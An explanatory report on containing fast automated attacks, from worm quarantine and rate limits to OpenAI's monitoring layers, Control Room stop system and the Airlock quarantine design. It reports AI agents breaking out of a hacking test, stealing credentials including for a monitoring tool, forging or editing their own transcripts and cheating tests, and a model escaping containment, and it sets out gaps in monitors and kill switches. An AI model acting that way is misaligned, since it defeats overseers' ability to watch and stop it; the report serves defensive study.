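An AI agent can do damage with very few actions, so limiting its speed may not be enough. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a reference design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads. All the limits are therefore outside the agent, mostly in a gateway that its tool requests must pass through.

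Each agent, and each session of work, has a budget for:

- tool calls, which are requests to use other software
- changes to the system within a given period
- model tokens, the pieces of text that the AI model reads and writes (unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket)
- spending

Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a program that fails because of a fault in a separate database. The restarts make the problem worse, and no attacker is involved. If the agent restarts the program every 20 seconds, it will do so 180 times in an hour. A budget of three restarts an hour for that program would stop the restarts after 40 seconds.

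A circuit breaker backs up the budgets by stopping the agent and passing the problem to a person if repairs to the same object keep failing, the agent keeps making forbidden requests, or a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. The last condition can catch a useless repair even when the agent has plenty of budget left.

The design also restricts actions according to their consequences. In live systems, agents can read information and propose changes freely, but a person has to approve any direct change, and agents may not delete running programs at all. The cluster's central control software enforces the deletion ban separately, so it still applies if an attacker steals the agent's credentials and bypasses the gateway.

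Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is not known how often these limits would stop a real attack or interrupt useful work. An agent could also stay within its budget, break no rule and still make a harmful change.

### When one attacker has many accounts

A rate limit's main weakness is that it usually applies to a single account, address or machine, and an attacker may have many. The token bucket above allows one account 3,605 actions an hour, so an attacker with 1,000 accounts can take about 3.6 million. A worm has a similar advantage against the virus throttle. Each machine it infects comes with a new allowance, so the throttle slows the worm's doubling but does not prevent it.

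Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the output of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models, in more than 16 million exchanges.

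| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Over three months, that would be about seven a day, which many ordinary users would exceed. The number per account varied widely, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each must have made several thousand exchanges on average. In another case, one reselling network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

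None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that three leading American developers, not just Anthropic, disclosed large-scale attempts to copy their models that month.

Anthropic identified the campaigns by looking for coordination across accounts, because a single request could look harmless. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Finding coordinated accounts can reveal an attack that stays under every individual limit, but it requires the defender to identify the attacker, and the main advantage of a rate limit is that it works without doing so.

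### Limits that extra accounts cannot multiply

One alternative is to limit total use of the resource that the attacker wants. If a database releases no more than 10,000 records an hour in total, an attacker with 1,000 accounts gets no more than an attacker with one. Podala Narasimha's budget for each object works the same way. Ten agents might share a limit of three restarts for one program, instead of having three each.

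But an attacker can use up a shared limit and leave almost nothing for anyone else. Suppose honest users need 6,000 of the 10,000 records, and an attacker requests a million. If the database chooses requests at random, honest users get only about 60 of the records they need. The operator can reserve part of the limit for long-standing customers, but then has to decide which accounts to trust.

Another approach is to make each identity expensive. If an attacker wants a certain number of actions,

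cost of accounts = (actions wanted ÷ limit per account) × cost per account

At 670 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges require about 24,000 accounts. Setting them up would cost the attacker about $24,000 at $1 per account, or about $1.2 million at $50. Halving the limit per account would double either cost.

Whether that deters anyone depends on what the copied material is worth, and $1.2 million may be a small expense for a company developing AI models. Honest new users also have to pay or complete the checks. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This makes abuse harder where it is most common without burdening every customer. It does not help against an attacker who steals accounts that have already passed the checks.

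A defender can also limit actions that are hard to undo, no matter who requests them. For example, a bank might hold every large transfer to a new recipient for a day. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would still have to wait, and the bank would have time to cancel fraudulent transfers if somebody checked them. Podala Narasimha similarly prefers changes that people can review and reverse. The ban on deleting live programs also applies regardless of the number of agents.

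A rule of this kind also has to cover actions that change nothing on the defender's computers, such as copying a customer database. Podala Narasimha's design lets agents read live systems without approval, so it relies on a separate network rule that lets them send data only to approved destinations. If an outside company runs the AI model, that company must be an approved destination, and it receives whatever the agent passes to the model.

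## Isolating machines: automated response in computer networks

A rate limit slows an intruder but leaves them inside the network. To get them out, a defender has to cut off the machines and accounts they control, close the route they used and repair what they changed. Security teams call this incident response. Software now does much of it without waiting for a person, although people still handle most of the repair.

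### From the first signal to the repair

Suppose an employee opens a malicious email attachment on a company laptop. A largely automated response might go as follows, with hypothetical scores:

1. **Collect signals.** A security program on the laptop records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact.
2. **Score them.** The attachment starts a program that types commands, which raises the laptop's risk score to 20 out of 100. That program then reads stored passwords (60) and contacts an address that nobody in the company has used before (90).
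3. **Cut off the machine or account.** The score has passed the company's limit of 80, so the security program blocks all the laptop's traffic except its own link to the security team. Another program suspends the employee's account and ends any open sessions, because a suspended account can otherwise stay signed in.
4. **Block the route.** Software deletes the same attachment from other inboxes and blocks the unfamiliar address across the company.
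5. **Patch.** Someone fixes the flaw that let the attachment run commands.
6. **Restore.** Someone wipes the laptop, reinstalls its software, changes the passwords and reconnects it.

Companies can automate the first four steps fairly safely for ordinary laptops, because reconnecting a laptop takes minutes if the alert was false. They more often ask a person before cutting off a server that runs payroll or holds a hospital's records. People also usually test patches before installing them, since a patch can break other software. Restoring is the hardest step to automate, because somebody has to judge whether the intruder is gone.

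OpenAI got that judgment wrong just before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had taken over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Staff took the server offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and had a rebuilt server running early the next day. The hacking tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again, and they were soon passing messages through the rebuilt server by a new method. They then exploited another flaw in it that nobody had known about.

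### How fast worm containment has to be

Research on computer worms explains why cutting off machines is the step most worth automating. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that people needed days to write and test a patch, and that owners were slow to install it. During the Code Red outbreak of 2001, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. Recognizing a worm's traffic well enough to block it is much easier than understanding the flaw and repairing it.

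Their simulations tested how quickly blocking would have to start to contain a worm like Code Red. The model had 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion internet addresses, and each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second. A defense succeeded if, in at least 95 percent of the simulated outbreaks, no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

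They compared two ways of blocking the worm:

- **Blocking by address** ignores all traffic from machines known to be infected. It worked if the response took less than 20 minutes.
- **Blocking by content** ignores any message that matches a known pattern in the worm. It worked if the response took less than two hours.

The 20-minute limit comes from how fast the worm searches. About one address in 11,900 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying 10 addresses a second needs about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the defense blocks each machine sooner than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out. If blocking takes longer, the number of infected machines keeps growing, even if every one is eventually blocked.

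Blocking by content allows more time to respond because one pattern stops every copy of the worm, including copies on machines not yet identified as infected. A worm that changes its own code as it spreads removes this advantage, because each version may need a new pattern.

Faster worms leave less time for either method. When the simulated worm made 100 tries a second, blocking had to start within 3 minutes by address or 18 minutes by content to keep the worm to 10 percent of the vulnerable machines. At 1,000 tries a second, even blocking by content had to start within about 2 minutes. A worm's early growth depends on its tries per second multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines. By that measure, Slammer was about 80 times as fast as the simulated Code Red, which would shrink the two-hour limit to about 90 seconds.

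All these figures assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested the filters in only some of the internet's networks, keeping the worm at Code Red's speed and the response time at two hours.

| Where the filters are | Share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | Less than 1% |
| Customer networks in 75% of the internet's component networks | More than 25% |
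| The 20 largest internet providers | A minority |
| The 40 largest internet providers | Less than 5% |

Filtering works better at the large providers because they carry other networks' traffic as well as their own. The ten largest alone could filter almost 90 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

But a faster response could not make up for gaps in coverage. Filters at the 100 largest providers covered about 99.7 percent of the routes between networks. A worm making 100 tries a second could still infect 18 percent of the vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, even if the filters started working in less than a second. The same problem arises inside a company that can isolate nearly all its machines within seconds but has forgotten a few old servers.

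### Vigilante and automatic filters

Vigilante, a research system first presented in 2005, removed people from the whole sequence up to blocking. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, in *Vigilante*, describe a design in which ordinary computers detect a worm, warn each other and build their own filters:

1. Some machines act as detectors. They run the vulnerable program in a special mode that tracks all the data arriving from the network.
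2. If the program is about to run that data as commands, or let the data choose which commands to run, the detector stops it.
3. The detector packages the attack with an explanation of how it takes control, and sends this alert to other machines.
4. Each machine that receives the alert replays the attack in an isolated copy of the program. It ignores the alert if the attack does not work.
5. If the attack works, the machine analyzes which features of the message make it succeed and builds a filter that blocks messages with those features.

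The fourth step lets machines act on alerts without trusting each other. Without it, an attacker could send false alerts that trick thousands of computers into blocking legitimate traffic. The filter in the fifth step blocks some worms that change their code, because it looks for the parts of the message that the attack needs in order to work. Rewriting the rest of the message does not get the worm past the filter.

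In tests with real worms, detectors produced alerts in a small fraction of a second for Slammer and in under three seconds for Code Red. Other machines could check an alert in less than a tenth of a second. Detection was slow enough to burden a busy machine, so the design had a small share of machines do it for the rest.

A rough calculation shows why a small share of detectors may be enough. If one vulnerable machine in 1,000 is a detector, a worm that picks targets at random will infect about 1,000 machines before it reaches one. If the alert and the filters then take 10 seconds to reach everybody, a worm with Slammer's doubling time would have infected about 2,300 machines by then, or 3 percent of the 75,000 that Slammer is known to have reached. With one detector in 10,000, the infected share would be about ten times as high.

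Vigilante detects attacks that take control of a program by sending it malicious data, so it would not alert anyone to an intruder who signs in with a stolen password. This is a serious limit today, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face moved between machines mainly with stolen or forged credentials.

### Contests between automated defenders

Patching long remained the slow step in the sequence, done by people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held two contests to test whether machines could do it.

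In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven computer systems defended their own copies of a set of programs while attacking their opponents' copies. No person could help them during the contest, which lasted 96 rounds. The systems had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, write patches, and write attacks that would work against unpatched copies.

The scoring made patches costly. For each program in each round,

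score = availability × security × attack

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. The security score was 2 if no opponent broke in and 1 if any did. The attack score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many opponents the system broke into. Installing a patch also took the program out of service for a round, and that round scored zero.

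Suppose a system finds a flaw in its own program with 20 rounds left, and makes no attacks. If it leaves the flaw alone, it scores 40 points if nobody exploits the flaw and 20 if somebody exploits it in every round. If it patches, it scores nothing in the first round and 2 points in each of the other 19, for a total of 38. Patching therefore loses 2 points if nobody would have exploited the flaw and gains 18 if somebody would have exploited it in every round, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. If the patch also slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.9, the chance must be above 29 percent.

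ForAllSecure's Mayhem, which weighed drawbacks like these before installing a patch, won the contest. It kept its lead even though it malfunctioned for much of the second half. The contest showed that machines could find flaws, attack and patch without human help, but it used small programs on a simplified operating system that DARPA had made for it.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, used real open-source software and allowed contestants to build on large language models. The seven finalists together found 54 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted, using four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security. They patched 43 of these and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The contest measured how well the finalists' systems could repair software, but nobody attacked those systems, so it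 did not test their response to an intruder.

Since then, AI systems have moved from contests into ordinary security work, such as repairing Firefox at Mozilla. Hugging Face uses language models to pick out real threats from its daily security signals, and OpenAI has used its own models to look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure. OpenAI is also building tools that will regularly attack its research systems to check that their protections still work. Attackers have gained the same ability. During the events of July 2026, OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in commercial software while an attack was under way.

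A patch that takes 45 minutes to write would come far too late for a worm like Slammer, but well before most of the damage from Code Red. The remaining delay would be in testing and installing it.

### An espionage campaign and a one-person breach

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. It misled the model by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security company testing its customers' defenses.

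Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. At the peak of the attack, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it. Those approvals were probably the slowest part of the attack, so removing them would have left the targets less time to respond.

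Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the affected organizations. Its analysts used Claude to work through the large amount of data. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long detection took. Some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to verify its claims.

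Anthropic, whose AI the attackers used, was in a better position to respond than any single victim because it could see the whole campaign rather than one part of it, and could cut off the attackers' main tool. Anthropic could have done neither if the group had run an openly available model on its own computers.

In a longer breach, a single operator used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Gambit, a security company, disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. However quickly the AI carried out each step, the defenders would have had plenty of time to respond if they had known about the breach.

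### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented intrusion carried out by AI agents, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed timelines. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass OpenAI's hacking test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how they got in and moved between the company's systems. The third and fourth times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

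| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine first reveals internal information to the agents |
| July 11, 16:07 | The agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| July 11, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of computers |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
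| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The agents took 1,135 recorded actions on July 10, mostly looking for ways in. On July 11, when they found ways in, they took 7,677, an average of one every 11 seconds.

Hugging Face's response took about 46 hours, measured from the agents' first command on its machines to their last action. The company wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the attack had run through the weekend, so it probably noticed on Monday the 13th. If so, detection took well over half of that time, and deciding and acting took less than 15 hours.

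The attack was fast by human standards, but it left time for people to intervene. More than six and a half hours passed between the agents' first command and the stolen credential that gave them access to several groups of computers. A security team that received a clear warning in the first hour could have isolated the affected machines before then, even with a person approving each step.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them into an alert serious enough for someone to act on. The language models that sorted the alerts eventually connected the signals, but too late to prevent the agents from gaining control.

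Blocking the agents' traffic was also difficult because they passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face's own. A filter that blocked only suspicious addresses would have let this traffic through. A mistake made years earlier also helped the agents by giving one shared account administrator rights it did not need. Removing those rights in advance would have slowed the agents even if nobody had detected them.

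AI was most useful to Hugging Face after the attack. To restore its systems safely, the company had to know which passwords and keys to replace, but the agents had disguised much of the stolen data. A simple search of the records found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after an AI model helped them work out the disguise. If the company had relied on the simple search, the agents could still have had valid credentials after the repair.

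The damage was limited. According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. The agents had gained far more access than they used, so another attacker in the same position could have done much more harm.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Detection had worked, but the people deciding what to do did not recognize how serious the activity was.

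On July 19, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from its cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, gained full control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account. One agent solved its assigned hacking problem three minutes before staff began shutting the tests down. An automatic rule that paused the tests at the first alert would have prevented most of this, and a false alarm would have lost only some research time. OpenAI has since built a faster system for monitoring and stopping agents.

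OpenAI learned almost by chance that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. While investigating its own break-in, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled some of them because of the attack, as Willison also recounts. This exchange took place nine days after the agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face. Automation at either company could isolate machines, but people at the two companies had to contact each other to connect their investigations.

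### The CrowdStrike outage

Automatic defenses can also cause damage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for intruders on customers' computers. Windows machines that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

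The update was meant to help Falcon recognize a new attack technique. CrowdStrike sent such updates quickly to all customers, since a delay would leave them exposed. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon only after others had tried them, but that setting did not cover these smaller updates. This one made Falcon look for a 21st piece of input when it had received only 20, and a flaw in CrowdStrike's checking software let the update through. Because Falcon ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

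CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which is quick for a human response but was too late for most of the affected machines, because a computer that crashes on starting may never stay connected long enough to download a correction. Much of the repair was far slower than the spread of the fault, since technicians had to go from one computer to the next, restart each in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were working again after six days.

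One remedy is staged release, in which a company updates a few machines first and waits to see whether they keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its customers' machines and stopped at the first reports of crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later adopted staged release for these updates and gave customers more control over when to install them.

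Staged release takes time, during which an attack can spread. Suppose a company has 100,000 machines and a new filter with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all of them. Installing the filter everywhere at once would disable an average of 100 machines. Assuming that an infected machine is as bad as a disabled one, the company should install the filter immediately if a worm would infect 200 machines during an hour of testing, but test first if it would infect only 20. Because the number of infected machines keeps doubling, the right choice can change within the hour.

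Automatic rollback limits the damage from a faulty update. A machine keeps the previous version of its software and restores it if the machine crashes after an update. This has to work without a network connection, since the update may have broken the connection too. Microsoft has since added a recovery feature to Windows that instead uses a network connection. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it can enter a separate recovery system, connect to Microsoft and download a repair.

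Neither remedy helps if the faulty defense isolates machines without crashing them. A mistaken rule that disconnected every computer in a company could also disconnect the technicians trying to reverse it. Designers can guard against this by making each isolation order expire unless somebody renews it, and by limiting how many machines the software may isolate in an hour without approval. The limit has to be high enough for a real outbreak, because a worm that infected more machines than that would have extra time to spread.

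Another safeguard is to use a mix of operating systems and security products. Apple and Linux computers kept working during the outage, as did Windows machines with other security software. A hospital that ran two security products, each on half its machines, would lose only half of them to a faulty update. But it would have to maintain both products, and an intruder who could get past either one would have a way in.

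## Watching and stopping AI agents

A company that runs an AI agent can watch and stop it more directly than the owner of a network under attack can. The company can read the reasoning the agent writes before acting, measure activity inside the model, and stop running the model. OpenAI has described how it does all three, mostly in accounts published after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

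### From finished sessions to live ones

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the company's earlier approach. In March 2026, an AI model reviewed the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session had ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can lead to a repair, but it comes too late to interrupt the agent. If an agent copies a password 10 minutes into a six-hour session, the review can't detect it for at least another 5 hours and 50 minutes.

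OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced wider monitoring on August 18. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the company had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have dangerous hacking abilities. The technology news site TechSpot reported that monitoring became mandatory whenever Astra used tools, and whenever other highly capable models used them during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing. The monitors look for signs of data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behavior and attempts to get around safeguards.

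*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its newer monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after the break-in, when it knew what the attack looked like. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Two weeks before the break-in, staff received an alert about agents scanning the research network but let the test continue.

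### Four automated layers, then people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, which it numbers from zero:

- **Layer 0:** probes that measure activity inside the model
- **Layer 1:** an AI model that acts as a reviewer
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** a further automated investigation

People respond to what these layers find. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the automated investigator can page the safety, security and research teams.

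The probes come first because they are cheap. At each step of its work, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A simple probe turns those numbers into a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is an activation and each w is a weight. Developers train the probe on labeled examples of harmful and harmless activity, using software that adjusts the weights until the harmful examples score high. The model has already calculated the activations for its own work, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation, whereas a reviewing model has to read the whole transcript.

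*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compared probes with asking a language model to monitor. Asking was reasonable when computing power was not limited, but probes could do much better with enough training examples. Developers have few real examples of an agent attacking another company, so a probe may miss a new kind of misbehavior. A language model can work from a written description of what to look for, which is a good reason to use both.

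In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal when models earned rewards by cheating on a task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model is working. The company sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, so it stands to gain from the result. The finding is still relevant to the July attack, in which the agents were looking for ways to cheat on a test.

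Probes also do not depend on what an agent writes. According to Henry, METR's investigators found that the July agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents had made small changes to about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. Henry argues that investigators should also have been able to examine the model's internal activity. But Henry quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who warned in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models doing long tasks.

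### What layering saves and what it loses

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, each costing $1 in computing, and 20 of them are harmful. A probe costs 1 cent per transcript, a review 30 cents and an investigation $10. Each automated stage passes on 90 percent of the harmful transcripts it receives.

| Stage | Transcripts checked | Harmful ones among them | Computing cost |
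|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100,000 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Reviewing model | 10,000 | 18 | $3,000 |
| Investigating agents | 200 | About 16 | $2,000 |
| People | 30 | About 15 | None |

The monitoring costs $6,000, or 6 percent of the cost of running the agents. Giving every transcript to the reviewing model would cost $30,000, and investigating every one would cost $1 million. Layering also eases the base-rate problem, because about half the cases that reach people are real.

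But about five of the 20 harmful transcripts never reach a person, even though each stage catches 90 percent of those it receives. A developer who published only the probes' detection rate would make the whole system look better than it is. Fewer transcripts are lost if the stages miss the same kinds, because the later stages then tend to flag the harmful transcripts that the probes pass on.

OpenAI's real monitoring uses more computing power than this example. It takes roughly 20 percent as much as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it. The company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so it is unclear how much computing power monitoring uses across OpenAI.

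OpenAI evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having red-teamers try to defeat it. Audits are a slow way to find rare failures. In the example, the probes hold back 90,000 transcripts, two of them harmful. If auditors read 1,000 of those at random, they have about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one harmful transcript. They would have to read about 26,000 for an even chance. Simulated attacks avoid this problem because the testers know where they put them, but a good score applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

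### How long people have to decide

OpenAI also set a 30-minute target, which news reports describe differently:

- TechSpot reports two limits. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a possible breach within 30 minutes.
- eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a 30-minute limit for confirming that an alert is false.
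- The Next Web describes a 30-minute target for raising an alert and says that a run stops if staff cannot clear it "in that window".

If the two limits are separate, a harmful run could continue for an hour after the system first detected it. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents acted about once every 11 seconds. At that pace, agents could take about 330 actions in an hour, or about 160 in half an hour.

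In all three reports, the activity stops unless somebody clears the alert, so a slow decision no longer leaves the agent running indefinitely. On July 19, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert to begin stopping its tests. A 30-minute limit on that decision would have stopped them about five hours sooner. The limit would not have helped with the June alert that staff looked at and wrongly dismissed.

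For some long-running sessions, OpenAI uses a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing a limit set by the user or the company. The user can then inspect what happened and decide whether to let the work continue. Users know what they asked for, which helps them spot a false alarm, but someone waiting for the work to finish may approve too quickly.

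### The failed stop of September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside service through a gap in its network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives times that show where the response failed.

| Approximate time after the model got out | Event |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
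| 18 minutes | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 168 minutes | Somebody stops the run by hand, after the automatic stop has failed |

The next table shows how much difference other improvements would have made, if everything else had stayed the same.

| Change | Time until the run ends |
|---|---|
| None | 168 minutes |
| Instant detection | 153 minutes |
| The person stops the run on acknowledging the alert | 18 minutes |
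| The automatic stop works as soon as the alert comes | 15 minutes |

Instant detection would have saved 15 minutes, about 9 percent of the total, while a working automatic stop would have saved 153 minutes, about 91 percent. The monitor worked reasonably well and a person responded quickly, but neither ended the run.

An automatic stop can make people respond more slowly if they assume it has worked. Software should therefore check that the model has stopped producing output, and page somebody again if it has not. Operators also need to practice using the stop, because a fault in a rarely used mechanism can go unnoticed until an emergency.

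OpenAI paused training, tests and tool use for its most capable models while it checked its repairs, and resumed on October 1. It decided not to continue training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Any connection therefore acts as a tripwire. False alarms should be rare, because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online.

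### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, tests and data processing. It halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

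1. A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or orders a pause.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

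This method does not need the agent's cooperation. An agent needs the model to decide on each new action, so it can do nothing new once the software stops running the model. The same applies to the job's other agents, so sub-agents cannot keep working after their coordinator has shut down. But blocking the model does not by itself stop an ordinary program that the agent has already started, such as a script that copies files. Somebody must stop that program separately.

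The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. Checking with Control Room before every request would put a heavy load on it and could slow legitimate work, so the software stores a job's permission for a short time. During that time, it may keep accepting the job's requests even after Control Room has withdrawn permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and wants to make stops immediate.

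A single agent that acts every 11 seconds could take about three more actions in 35 seconds. A thousand agents that each act every 10 seconds could take about 3,500 between them, and a worm with Slammer's doubling time would grow about 17-fold. In an incident like the one in September, though, removing the delay would make little difference. If an alert takes 15 minutes and the stop takes 35 seconds, an instant stop would shorten the response by less than 4 percent, so faster detection would help more.

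Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would also stop itself. The drawback is that a technical fault can halt harmless research across the company. OpenAI can tolerate that more easily than a hospital could, because delaying an experiment does less damage than delaying a treatment.

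Failing closed does not help if the monitor fails unnoticed. Control Room would receive no order to stop a harmful job, and the job would keep its permission. This risk is realistic, because in July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools. A designer could reduce the risk by requiring the monitor to send a signal every minute and pausing the jobs it watches if the signal stops. An attacker who could forge the signal would still get past this safeguard.

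The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI says its public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline. Neither can stop a stolen model running on someone else's computers, because that copy would run without checking for OpenAI's permission.

### Cutting off part of a group

When many agents work together, stopping all of them may destroy much useful work, but stopping only the one that made a mistake may not be enough. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops only the agents and actions that a mistake has reached.

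In one smart-home test, a planning agent wrote a device schedule that contained an error. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and switched a lamp on and off. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. Once the assistant had read the error, stopping the planner could no longer prevent the assistant from sending faulty commands to the lamp.

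Airlock works in four steps:

1. Every agent sends its messages and actions through a supervising program, which keeps the passwords out of the agent's hands. An agent that delegates work cannot pass on more permissions than it has.
2. The supervising programs record what each agent receives and when.
3. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock searches the record for every agent that used it, then for every agent that used those agents' output, and so on.
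4. Airlock pauses the affected agents and holds back their pending actions. The other agents carry on.

The results below are averages of five runs in which the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started serving users.

| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the error | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
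| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | About 33 | 10 |

Full quarantine, the default, did no better here than stopping the team, because the error had already affected everything the assistant was doing. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct, while Airlock kept only nine correct.

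The optimized cut is meant to separate the affected agents from the actions that need protection with the least disruption. It removed the assistant's permission to control the lamp but let it keep answering questions. Nearly all of those answers depended on the faulty schedule, so this option makes sense only when a wrong answer does little harm.

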